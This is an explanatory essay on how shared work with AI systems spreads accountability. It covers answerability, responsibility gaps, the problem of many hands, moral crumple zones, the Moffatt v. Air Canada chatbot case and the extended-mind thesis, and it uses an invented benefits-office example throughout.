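# How shared work with AI spreads accountability and weakens human moral agency

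## What it means to be responsible for an outcome and to answer for it

People increasingly work with AI systems that read documents, recommend decisions and draft text. When this work goes wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the person who approved it, the employer or the firm that built the system has to answer for it. Philosophers argue about who is responsible in such cases, and psychologists measure how responsible people feel when a machine helps them. The two debates are connected by a further worry that people who stop answering for what they produce gradually lose some of their capacity to act as moral agents. Judging that worry requires separating several things that are all called responsibility, and one example is enough to show the differences.

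In an invented example, a benefits office uses an AI system that reads each claim, recommends whether to grant or refuse it, and drafts the decision letter. An officer must approve each letter before it goes out. One officer receives a recommendation to refuse a disability claim because the claimant's savings are above the limit. He has forty more to clear before evening. He reads the draft, finds it clear and properly laid out, and approves it. The refusal is wrong because the system counted a compensation payment as savings, although the rules exempt it. A bank letter in the file explains where the money came from, but the officer did not open it. The claimant rings the office and asks him why he refused her.

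### What the claimant can ask for

She puts her question to the officer because he is a moral agent. Moral agency is the capacity to choose freely, to deliberate about moral reasons and to act on them. The legal philosopher Duff, in *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?*, treats the ability to respond to reasons as central to being a responsible subject. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, list the minimum capacities as moral awareness, reflection, understanding, motivation, deliberation and judgment. They report wide agreement that no autonomous system today is a moral agent. The officer has these capacities, whether or not he used them on her file.

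A person responsible for an outcome is also answerable for it, which means that others may rightly ask him for reasons or some other fitting response. In Duff's example (*Legal and Moral Responsibility*, 2009), a driver tells a neighbour that he has run into her parked car. She does not blame him yet, but she expects an explanation and could fault him for walking off with a shrug. He may justify what he did (he swerved to miss a child) or excuse it (the steering failed, although he looked after the car). Either way he concedes that the damage was his doing. He would be denying this if he replied that somebody else was driving, or that an unforeseeable fit had knocked him out at the wheel.

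The officer can reply in the same ways. "The bank letter was missing from the file" would be an excuse, if it were true. "The system decided", like "somebody else was driving", is a denial that he did it rather than a request for understanding about something he did. Much of the argument about AI and responsibility is about how easy that reply becomes and whether it is ever true.

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, contrasts the answerable person with an eyewitness, who only gives a detached report of what happened. Someone who answers gives the reasons he acted on and the good he saw in acting. An officer who tells the claimant that the system read her balance as savings is speaking as an eyewitness to his own decision. Vallor and Vierkant point out that a harmed person may care more about an apology, a remedy or a reform than about reasons. They think a person can even owe an answer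 for something he did not do. If a passing driver scrapes a borrowed car that was safely parked, the borrower still has to tell the owner what happened and help with the police report.

Blameworthiness, which means deserving blame for a wrong, is narrower than answerability. In Duff's account, answerability creates a presumption of blame, which a good enough answer defeats. The officer could therefore owe the claimant an explanation and, if it is good enough, deserve no blame. On a common view, being blameworthy means that everyone can fittingly blame the agent to the same degree. Köglsperger (2026), in *Fitting Blame and the Partiality Problem*, objects that whether blame is fitting seems to depend on relationships. The claimant's brother might fittingly resent the officer in a way that a stranger who read about the case would not.

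Accountability involves institutions. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify his conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens requires that consequences be possible because otherwise the actor merely supplies information. The officer is accountable to his supervisor if she can query the refusal and discipline him for it. An appeals tribunal might deal only with the department and never learn his name. Publishing error rates on a website would make the department transparent but, on Bovens's definition, not yet accountable, since no particular forum would be examining anyone. *The Reciprocity of Criminal Responsibility* (Duff, 2024) uses accountability more broadly, with answerability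 and liability as its two dimensions. Bovens's narrower sense usefully separates what an institution can demand from what one person owes another.

Finally, ownership here means regarding a decision or a piece of work as one's own, not owning it legally. The officer might sign the letter and still think of it as the system's. He might also have to answer to the tribunal for a refusal he never regarded as his.

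### Knowledge and control

Philosophers usually hold a person morally responsible for an act only if the person had enough control over it and knew enough about it. Duff gives the example of a guest who knocks over a valuable vase in a hallway. The guest caused the breakage but is not to blame if a running child shoved him into the vase, or if the owner had just put it behind the door he opened.

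*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, divides the knowledge condition into awareness of the act, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives to it. The officer knew that he was refusing a claim, that a refusal leaves someone without money, and that he could have opened the file. He did not know that the payment was exempt, or that this refusal was therefore wrong.

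Most philosophers hold that such ignorance does not excuse a person who is to blame for it, and the officer could have read the bank letter. A lapse like his is called a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves a person unaware that what he does later is wrong. In the encyclopedia's example, a worker at a fitness centre throws away an instruction booklet unread and later mistakes the button for a treadmill for a light switch. Volitionists apply the knowledge test to the benighting act as well. On their view, the officer is to blame for leaving the file shut only if he realised at the time that this was wrong, or if the lapse resulted from an earlier one that he did recognise as wrong. An officer who gradually began approving drafts unread, over months in which they were nearly always right, may never have realised he was doing anything wrong, and would then be nearly blameless on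 this view. Opponents of volitionism reply that people could then escape blame simply by not thinking about what they do. They hold that a belief can count even when the person isn't thinking about it, and the officer would have agreed at once, if asked, that the drafts are sometimes wrong.

Control raises a similar difficulty. On the account of the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* calls the most influential of its kind, responsibility requires "guidance control". A person has it when the act comes from a process that is the person's own and that responds to reasons. One can test whether the officer had it by imagining that the file contained a stronger reason to grant the claim. If he reads files, he would probably have decided differently. If he approves whatever the draft recommends, he would have refused her no matter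 what reasons the file contained. Fischer and Ravizza use this failure to respond to reasons to explain why people under hypnosis are not responsible. But unlike a hypnotised person, the officer let his habit form, so we also have to ask how he came to work that way.

Vallor and Vierkant think that both conditions are a distraction where AI is concerned. They cite psychological research, though they grant that its replicability is disputed, suggesting that even people working without any machine often do not know why they acted and control their conduct less than they suppose. We still hold such people responsible. If that is right, the opacity of the system cannot by itself excuse the officer. Other writers see a responsibility gap in such cases. *Responsibility gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines such a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can attribute and how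 much robust intuitions call for.

### Actual, assigned and felt responsibility

So far the discussion has concerned the officer's actual responsibility, meaning what he is really responsible for under a given moral theory. Assigned responsibility is what observers or institutions hold him responsible for, and felt responsibility is what he sees himself as responsible for. Any one of the three can change without the others changing.

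If the bank letter had been lost in the post room before it reached the file, the officer's actual responsibility would be lower under any theory with a knowledge condition. But if nobody found out about this, the department would still name him in its report, and he would feel as bad as before.

Or suppose that the letter was in the file after all, and that an inquiry six months later attributes the error to the software supplier. The inquiry changes who is assigned responsibility, but not what the officer knew or did, nor what he feels if he never hears of it. A rule issued beforehand, by contrast, would have given him a duty to check, and on Kiener's account a duty to guard against a harm is part of what makes a person answerable for it. Such rules may still do little to change conduct. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants selected job applicants with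 the help of an AI dashboard. Those warned about system errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but those told about their own responsibility for the decision did not.

Felt responsibility can shift on a rumour. A colleague tells the officer that the system outperforms everyone in the building, and the refusal weighs on him less, although it is the same refusal and his name is still on it. There is some laboratory evidence for an effect of this kind. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked participants to sort items into intact and defective with the help of an automatic classifier. They compared the share of the outcome that a person making the best use of the classifier would contribute, the share that participants did contribute, and the share that participants thought was theirs. Their formula for the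 human share is

Responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

where X is the person's choice, Y is the machine's classification, and H is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The top line is the uncertainty that remains about the person's choice once one knows the machine's output; the bottom line is the uncertainty before one knows it.

Invented figures for the benefits office show how the formula works. An officer who always follows the recommendation scores zero, because anyone who knows the recommendation knows his decision. If the system recommends refusal in half of all claims and he departs from it in one file out of ten, equally often in each direction, he scores about 47 per cent. If he ignores it and tosses a coin, he scores 100 per cent. Douer and Meyer are measuring causal responsibility, which bears on the control condition but leaves the moral question open, so they do not treat the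 coin-tossing officer as a model of moral responsibility.

Participants in Douer and Meyer's study rated their own responsibility fairly closely in line with their real contributions. Those who were poor at the task rated their responsibility at 2.5 on average with an accurate classifier and 4.3 with a weaker one, while the better participants averaged 3.9 and 4.9. But the strongest influence on the ratings was how good participants believed the classifier to be, ahead of how much they had contributed. The poor performers also overrated themselves. With the accurate classifier, they relied on it too little and took a much larger share of the decision than they should have. A larger human share in the decision therefore does not always make the sorting more accurate.

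A study that finds officers feel less responsible does not show that they are less responsible. Similarly, a court ruling that holds an officer responsible is not evidence of how the officer feels.

### The claim as a chain

The claim that shared work with AI weakens moral agency has four links:

1. A person and an AI system divide the work.
2. It becomes unclear who must answer for the result.
3. The person feels less responsible and offers fewer reasons.
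4. Over time, the person's capacity to act as a moral agent weakens.

Finding out whether people and systems really divide the work requires observing what officers do with the drafts, since an organisation chart does not show this. Douer and Meyer warn that putting a human into the loop does not ensure that the human contributes anything meaningful. Whether dividing the work also divides moral responsibility is a separate question that has to be argued.

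It can be unclear who must answer for an outcome in two ways. Moral theory may give no clear verdict, which only argument can show. Or claimants, managers and tribunals may be unable to tell whom to ask, which researchers can find out by studying the rules and asking observers to judge cases. In the invented case, the officer might plainly owe the claimant an answer in theory, but in practice she might not reach him because the switchboard staff don't know who he is.

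To test whether AI makes people feel less responsible for an outcome and less able to give reasons for it, researchers need to randomly assign them to work with or without an AI system. They have to measure the two effects separately, because a person can feel guilty but be unable to explain the outcome, or the reverse. To show that unclear accountability is the cause, they would also have to vary how clear it is who must answer for the outcome while keeping the AI's help the same. Otherwise, people may feel less responsible just because they think the AI is good at the job.

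Testing whether agency weakens over time would take months or years, not one laboratory session. Researchers would have to follow the same people throughout, compare them with similar people who worked without the AI system, and test how both groups handle moral reasons when the system is switched off. The claim also needs an argument that disuse can weaken moral agency. Vallor and Vierkant argue that responsible agency is a skill that people maintain through practice and through the reactions of others, so it is more like being a competent mountain biker than being lactose intolerant. If they are wrong and it is a stable trait, an officer who has approved drafts unread for five years has picked up a bad habit but could still weigh a claimant's reasons as well as he ever did.

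## How responsibility spreads over many people and an AI system

The officer who approved the refusal was the last of many people who contributed to it. Suppose a lawyer in the department drew up the list of exempt payments and left off the scheme that had compensated this claimant. Engineers at the supplier built the part of the system that reads bank statements and tested it on sample files, none of which included such a payment. A purchasing manager chose the supplier because it was cheap, and the officer's own manager set the daily quota that kept him from opening files. Each of them could blame the others with some justification.

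In a 1980 article about public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that so many people contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands. He thought citizens could still judge officials individually for what each had contributed.

Responsibility can be hard to assign for two reasons, which need different remedies. Sometimes a person is clearly to blame, but nobody outside the organization can find out who. An inquiry with the power to demand documents could solve that. In other cases, each lapse is too slight to deserve blame but together the lapses do serious harm, so an inquiry would find no culprit. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) describes corporate wrongs that build up from such lapses.

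Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, use automated driving to show what AI adds. A driver shares the task with a system that a car maker assembled from other firms' software, and that may draw on data from thousands of other drivers. Agencies set the standards, regulate the traffic and license the driver. This much is the old problem of many hands, with more people involved. But the system may also change as it takes in new data, and even its designers may be unable to follow how it produces its outputs. The people involved therefore more often have a good excuse, because none of them could have foreseen the harm.

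### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) built an influential argument on that excuse in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the usual condition that people are responsible only if they had knowledge and control.

Ordinary machines meet this condition through a division of responsibility between operator and manufacturer. The operator learns from the manual what the machine will do, and accepts responsibility for the results by running it as specified. If the machine departs from its specification, responsibility goes back to the manufacturer. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the maker is responsible.

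Occasionally neither party has control. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss.

Machines that learn while in use make such cases common, in his view, because the rules they follow change after they leave the factory. Suppose the Mars vehicle now steers itself, using its own record of which terrain was easy to cross, and again falls into a hole. The operator gave no command, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle gathered the misleading data on Mars. Or suppose a lift that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he loses money because he misses a meeting. The maker could not have predicted this, because the lift had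 changed its own settings since installation.

Matthias gives technical reasons for the unpredictability. Older expert systems store their knowledge as written rules, which engineers can read and correct. A neural network stores it in the strengths of many connections, so engineers can test how the network behaves but can't see directly what it has learned or failed to learn. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so an error doesn't prove that someone built the system badly.

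Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, reduce the argument for responsibility gaps to two premises. The first is that self-learning systems cannot themselves be morally responsible. The second is that in some situations no programmer, user or owner can justly be held responsible for what the system does. It follows that nobody can justly be held responsible for some harms. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued the same about autonomous weapons. He wrote that blaming the programmer or the commanding officer would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

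Matthias's argument applies less to the benefits officer than one might expect, because it concerns machines that act without a person checking each result. One of his examples is a system that detects lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. He rejects the idea of having an expert verify each diagnosis, because the system is meant for places without one. In the benefits office, the officer was an expert who could check the system's result by opening the file, without having to predict what the system would do. If the quota left him no time to open it, he lacked control mainly because of a manager's decision rather than the neural network. Matthias's gap can appear in shared work of this kind only if the human check is impossible or too superficial to give any control.

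### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the term "responsibility gap" covers several problems, and they distinguish four gaps. The examples in the table are invented.

| Gap | What is missing | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | The lawyer, the engineers and the officer all have good excuses |
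| Moral accountability | People able to explain their reasons to one another | The officer can't tell the claimant why the payment counted as savings |
| Public accountability | Public bodies able to explain their decisions to a public forum | The department refers the tribunal to the supplier, which keeps its method secret |
| Active responsibility | People aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | The engineers look only at how many files the system clears |

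Culpability here is blameworthiness. Moral accountability is close to what the previous section called answerability, and public accountability to accountability in Bovens's sense.

Only the culpability gap is a shortage of responsibility. In the other three, somebody has a duty and cannot or does not fulfil it. An officer who can't explain the refusal still owes the claimant an explanation, so his silence is not evidence that nobody is responsible.

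Closing one gap may leave another open. A law that made the supplier pay for every wrongful refusal would compensate the claimant without giving her any reasons. A system that displayed its reasons would let the officer explain the refusal, if he read them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise both remedies when people present either as a complete solution. They call faith in better liability rules "legal solutionism" and faith in more explainable AI a form of "technical solutionism".

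Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give practical reasons for worrying about gaps in culpability. If people can regularly escape blame, they have less incentive to be careful, and victims are less likely to get compensation. Victims may also lose any legitimate target for their resentment and look for a scapegoat. The active responsibility gap bears most directly on moral agency because it concerns whether people notice their duties and care about them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci identify this gap as a risk, but experiments and fieldwork are needed to find out how often it occurs.

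### A formal test

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, define a gap precisely enough that one can check an office procedure for it. In their model, several agents act once each, in a fixed order, and each knows what the earlier ones did. An agent is responsible for a harm if the harm occurred and the agent had an action that would have guaranteed its prevention, whatever the later agents did. In symbols, agent *i* out of *n* is responsible when

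¬γ ∧ ∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ

Here γ means that no harm occurs, and vᵢ is agent *i*'s choice. The part before the ∧ means that the harm did occur. The rest means that, with the earlier choices unchanged, agent *i* had a choice that would have prevented the harm whatever choices followed.

A procedure has a responsibility gap if a harm can occur for which no agent is responsible. It allows diffusion of responsibility if a harm can occur for which two or more agents are responsible. Jiang and Naumov illustrate diffusion with two factories on a river whose fish die only if both pollute it. Each factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, and each can blame the other. The model defines diffusion by which agents are actually responsible, regardless of how responsible they feel.

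Now suppose that the AI system, the officer and a supervisor each had to approve a wrongful refusal, in that order. Any of them could have stopped it by withholding approval. This is a case of diffusion because all three are responsible.

Suppose instead that two approvals are enough, and all three approve. The AI system could not have guaranteed a different result, because the officer and the supervisor might both have approved anyway. The officer could not have either, because the supervisor might have given the second approval. The supervisor could not have changed the result, because the refusal already had two approvals when the file arrived. Nobody is responsible for the refusal, so this case is a responsibility gap.

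The rule that two approvals are enough can produce a wrongful refusal in four ways:

| AI system | Officer | Supervisor | Responsible under the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| approves | approves | approves | nobody |
| approves | approves | withholds | nobody |
| approves | withholds | approves | supervisor |
| withholds | approves | approves | officer and supervisor |

When only the supervisor withholds approval, the officer's approval is decisive, because the refusal would fail without it. Yet he isn't responsible under the definition, because he could not have been sure when he signed that his approval would be decisive. Most people would surely say he bears some responsibility, so requiring the power to guarantee the outcome seems too strict.

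The definition can also assign responsibility to an agent that cannot answer for its decision. Suppose the first person approves the refusal, the second withholds approval, and the AI system then approves it. The system's approval settles the matter, so it alone is responsible. Formally there is no responsibility gap, but the claimant has no person to hold to account. The system also has nothing at stake in her case, an imbalance that Vallor and Vierkant call a vulnerability gap. Jiang and Naumov say that, for now, responsibility for artificial agents should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. That is sensible, but it brings back the problem of many hands.

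A deeper objection concerns the principle Jiang and Naumov build on, that a person is responsible for what he did only if he could have done otherwise. They take it from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who stated it in order to attack it. Kiener retells Frankfurt's kind of example, in which a neuroscientist stands ready to make a person perform an act if the person shows any sign of not doing it. The person does it unprompted, so the neuroscientist never interferes. The person could not have avoided the act but seems fully responsible for it. An officer who approves a wrongful refusal that would have gone through without him is in a similar position. The formal gap shows that nobody could have prevented the harm alone, but someone may still be to blame.

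The definitions are more useful to people designing procedures. Jiang and Naumov discuss clemency in US states where a condemned prisoner lives only if both a board and the governor support the petition. If the board refuses, no one is responsible for the execution under the definition, because the governor cannot overrule the board and the board could not have saved the prisoner alone. Reversing the order in which they act doesn't help. Letting one person decide everything avoids both responsibility gaps and diffusion, as do some less drastic procedures.

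It can be hard, however, to tell whether a procedure avoids diffusion or gaps. Jiang and Naumov prove that testing for diffusion is "Π₂-complete" and testing for gaps is "Π₃-complete". These are classes of problem with no known efficient general method. One can check the three approvers above by hand, but not a large organisation with hundreds of interlocking rules.

### Responsibility for using the system at all

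Matthias anticipates the obvious objection that people who deploy a system they can't predict are responsible for deploying it. He grants that a maker might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly warning of the dangers, but he treats that as separate from responsibility for the particular failure. He adds that there may have been no safer kind of system to sell.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks put more weight on the earlier choice. A drunk driver may have too little control to avoid a crash, but we still blame him because he chose to drive. They apply the same reasoning to what they call "enablers", such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, who may be far away when the harm happens. If a self-driving car crashes because its engineers were negligent, the engineers are indirectly to blame. If everyone took proper care, the crash was an accident and it would be a mistake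 to blame anyone. They conclude that there is no responsibility gap in either case.

They also argue that the idea of a gap is incoherent. On their definition, a gap exists when an artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed for it. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and one can have a reason to do something only if it is possible. So blame can't be fitting if it is impossible to place. The weak point is the principle that reasons require possibility, since a man who has gambled away a loan seems to have a reason to repay it even though he can't. The argument also doesn't rule out gaps on other definitions, such as Da Silva's, on which a gap is a mismatch between what theories attribute and what intuition calls for.

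Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that we should worry instead about "control gaps". A machine has a control gap when its control falls short of the moral control it ought to have or imitate, so that it exposes others to unacceptable risk. Its enablers have a duty to close the gap. This is a better guide to action than a dispute about whether blame has vanished. But suppose the department tested its system thoroughly and found that it made fewer mistakes than the officers. The wrongful refusal might then fall within an acceptable level of risk, and nobody would be to blame. The claimant would still have no money and no explanation. If someone had been negligent, she would have to find out whether it was the lawyer, the engineers or the purchasing manager.

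### Whether the gap is a new problem

The responsibility gap may not be a separate problem if tracing blame back from the machine always leads to many people. In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that it reduces either to the problem of many hands or to that of collective agency, the idea that a group such as a company can act and be responsible as a single agent. Which one depends on what we think AI systems are.

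Llorca Albareda holds that if an AI system is not a moral agent, or is one that can't bear responsibility, we face the problem of many hands. If a system could bear responsibility, he thinks we should understand it as we would a responsible collective agent. Neither case raises a further problem specific to machines.

He does think AI changes some things. It gives people new things to be responsible for, namely large databases and training criteria. AI systems are also numerous and widespread. In the benefits example, an officer who misunderstands the exemption gets his own files wrong, while the same mistake in the software could affect every office that uses it.

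Llorca Albareda's reduction helps people who work on AI learn from decades of thought about governments and companies. But the problem of many hands is itself unsolved, so the reduction leaves the difficulty unresolved. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks report that some philosophers argue for treating the organisation as a moral agent precisely because otherwise nobody could be blamed for certain corporate wrongs. The department could then be to blame for a refusal even if no employee deserves blame. But when the claimant rings, somebody has to speak for the department, and that person may know nothing about her file.

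### Too many people who must answer

Kiener thinks AI leaves us with too many responsible people, rather than too few, as the debate assumes. His argument rests on an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be callous of him to call it bad luck and say it had nothing to do with him. Kiener holds that the driver owes the parents an acknowledgement of his part, an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care.

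Kiener calls this "strict moral answerability". A person is strictly answerable for a harm if he caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if he was not at fault. Strict liability in law does not require fault either, but under it a person may be punished or have to pay compensation even if he took every care. Someone who is strictly answerable still has to answer for the harm, but he can avoid blame by showing that he was careful.

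Adding more people does not reduce each person's responsibility, a point Kiener borrows from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman. If two assassins fire at once and either bullet alone would have killed the victim, each is fully responsible for the death. If it took both bullets to kill, each assassin only contributed to the death, but Kiener still holds each answerable for all of it. The size of a person's contribution may affect how strong their obligation to answer is, but not whether they have one.

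This leads to a different verdict on the refusal that needed two approvals and got three. No approval was necessary and none was enough alone, so the case fits neither pair of assassins exactly. But the officer's approval was part of a sufficient pair, and since Kiener counts even very small contributions, the officer would be answerable. The supervisor is harder to judge because she signed after the matter was already settled. Kiener excuses a backup that never came into play, and the supervisor might claim to be one, although she did read a wrongful refusal and sign it.

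In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) considered networks of people and programs that cause harm through actions that are not wrong by themselves. He proposed holding everyone who contributed responsible by default, without looking for fault.

Kiener's argument depends heavily on his assumption that everyone involved in developing or using an AI system has a general duty to guard against its risks, as well as duties specific to their role. That is plausible for the supplier's engineers, but less clear for a lawyer who wrote the list of exemptions before anyone had thought of buying the system. If fewer people have the duty, responsibility is less abundant. Critics may also say that blame is missing, and that a surplus of answers doesn't replace it. Kiener replies that if there is a fair and workable practice of answering, it is unclear why we would need to blame anyone unless the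 answers reveal a fault. That may be true of an accident like the lorry driver's, but it will not satisfy someone who suspects that the department bought a bad system to save money.

Kiener admits that an abundance of responsibility is also a problem. Holding every contributor answerable is not feasible, and picking out a few is arbitrary and unjust. A dozen people may owe the benefits claimant an answer, but her letter names only the officer. Kiener suggests that someone in a suitable position could volunteer to answer, which would permit others to hold that person answerable without injustice.

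### When blame lands on the nearest person

Even when many people share responsibility, organisations often single out one person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. An AIhub article explains that the term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the energy of an impact. Elish's point was that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

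Responsibility can be spread over many people and still be assigned to one, which is what Elish describes. The department's report might blame the refusal on "human error by the approving officer" even if a dozen people contributed, or even if Matthias were right and nobody deserved blame. In the invented case, the officer deserves some blame because he didn't open the file, but it would be unjust to treat his share as the whole.

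The AIhub article adds that the same people prevent most failures through quiet corrective work, and that the AI gets the credit for the resulting reliability. An officer who catches nineteen bad drafts makes the system look good, but if he misses the twentieth, he is blamed for the error.

People who did not take every precaution can also be excused because the machine is blamed instead. Kneer and Christen distinguish this from blaming people who did take every precaution. Drawing on the philosopher John Danaher, they warn that manufacturers, owners and users could deliberately shift blame to the machine.

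Air Canada tried something close to this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its reply, he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused him the reduction.

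Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also argued that its customer, Moffatt, could have found the correct policy on another page. The tribunal member saw no reason why Moffatt should have to check one part of the website against another. He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

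In this case, the law could hold the company liable without finding out which of the many people behind the chatbot had made the mistake. But Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. Moffatt received compensation without learning why the answer was wrong, and no individual at the airline had to account for it.

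## Whether a person and an AI tool can form one agent

The debates about many hands and responsibility gaps treat the officer and the AI system as separate, but some philosophers doubt that a person is always separate from a tool he relies on all day. If the system is part of how the officer thinks, its misreading of the compensation payment may be his own, and blaming the system would then be like blaming his memory.

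### The extended mind

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that a mind can include things outside the body. One of their examples is Tetris, a computer game in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into slots. Turning a shape in one's head takes about a second, while turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to put it in place.

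Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to call the first method thinking but not the second. They argue that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would count it as thinking had it happened inside the head. They call the player and the computer a coupled system. Each affects the other, and the player does worse without the computer, as he would if he lost part of his brain.

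Clark and Chalmers then apply the same reasoning to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was there even before she remembered the address. Clark and Chalmers think that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They don't think the risk of someone stealing the notebook rules this out, since a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain.

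A variation on this case bears directly on responsibility. Twin Otto is physically identical to Otto, but he once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. Clark and Chalmers conclude that he believes the museum is on 51st Street, so they count the mistake in his notebook as his own false belief.

Defenders of "embedded cognition" accept that tools affect thinking but deny that they are ever part of it. In *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, Clowes, Smart and Heersmink use an imagined case to show why the dispute might matter for responsibility. Janet, a recruiter, relies on an AI system to assess candidates, and it turns out to discriminate by gender or ethnicity. If the system is only a tool, they suggest, attention falls on the developer, whose opaque software influenced her. If it is part of how she thinks, the biased decisions came from her own thinking, and we usually hold people responsible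 for what they decide.

Both inferences are too quick. A driver who never has his brakes checked is at fault when they fail, even though the brakes are not part of his mind. If Janet's system is part of her mind, then the developer has put a prejudice into her mind, which hardly excuses the developer. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

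### Whether the officer's system is part of his mind

Clark and Chalmers don't count everything a person consults as part of his mind. They list four features of Otto's notebook:

1. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, which is why it is there.

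The officer's system has the first two features, and it has the third if he approves whatever it recommends. It lacks the fourth, because he had never considered this claimant's savings before he read the draft. But Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a belief needs the fourth feature. If it doesn't, there is a reasonable case that the system is part of his mind.

Oddly, this theory makes it harder for the officer to disown an error if he relies on the system carelessly. The less he checks the drafts, the stronger the case for treating the system as part of him and its errors as his own. If he became suspicious and started opening files, the system would look more like an outside adviser.

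Heersmink (2016), in *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality*, treats this as a matter of degree. How closely a tool is integrated with its user depends on such things as how much he trusts it, how far he has adapted it to himself, and whether information flows both ways. An engineer who consults a professional code of ethics gets help from it, but the integration is shallow because somebody else wrote the code and he adds nothing to it. The officer's case is similar, since he receives a finished draft and sends back only his approval. An officer who worked through several drafts with the system, adding facts from the file each time, would be closer to Otto. On Heersmink's measure, contributing more to the work can make the tool more a part of the person.

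Even if the system counts as part of the officer's mind, he may not be to blame, because people often make innocent mistakes with their own memories. He could no longer deny that he did it by saying "The system decided," but he could still offer an excuse, for example that the system had never misread a payment before and he had no reason to expect it.

### Devices that supply or remove moral agency

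A tool might also affect whether its user is a moral agent at all. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) consider this possibility for "AI-extenders", devices that use AI to do a substantial part of a person's thinking. They borrow a notation in which A is the person and E is the device. A[E] is a single extended agent, in which the device has no autonomy and works only as part of the whole. A+E is a collective of two agents acting together.

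Their example of A[E] is a taxi driver who navigates a city expertly with an app and could hardly do so without it. She isn't collaborating with the app as she might with a colleague who read the map for her. They contrast such tools with autonomous systems like delivery robots.

Telakivi and colleagues consider someone a moral agent if and only if the person has free choice, deliberates about moral reasons, and has the motivation and ability to act on that deliberation. They adapt these conditions from the philosopher Himma.

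They then describe six people whose devices make the difference between meeting a condition and failing it.

| Person | Situation without the device | Device | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mari | Severe borderline personality disorder leaves her unable to control her impulses | A shirt that improves impulse control | Gains free choice |
| Riku | He wants to respond to other people's feelings but can't recognise them | A helmet that detects emotion in faces and voices | Gains moral deliberation in social situations |
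| Lisa | Depression keeps her from doing what she knows she should | A pump that tracks her mood and injects chemicals to raise her motivation | Gains motivation |
| Reko | He is a busy father who wants help with his schedule | An assistant that plans his tasks and suggests replies | Loses free choice as the device takes over his daily decisions |
| Jari | He wants a better memory | A memory enhancer that sometimes produces false memories | Loses sound moral deliberation |
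| Sari | She is tired of the effort of being good | A "moral enhancer" that prompts her to do the right thing | Loses her own motivation to do right |

These six cases are thought experiments. Telakivi and colleagues say that much of the necessary technology exists, but that most of the devices are not yet in use. The closest real device they mention is a wristband, connected to a heart-rate belt, that detects a coming emotional outburst in a child with ADHD and suggests ways to calm down. The cases show what would follow if a device had such effects, but they aren't evidence that any real device or office AI system has them.

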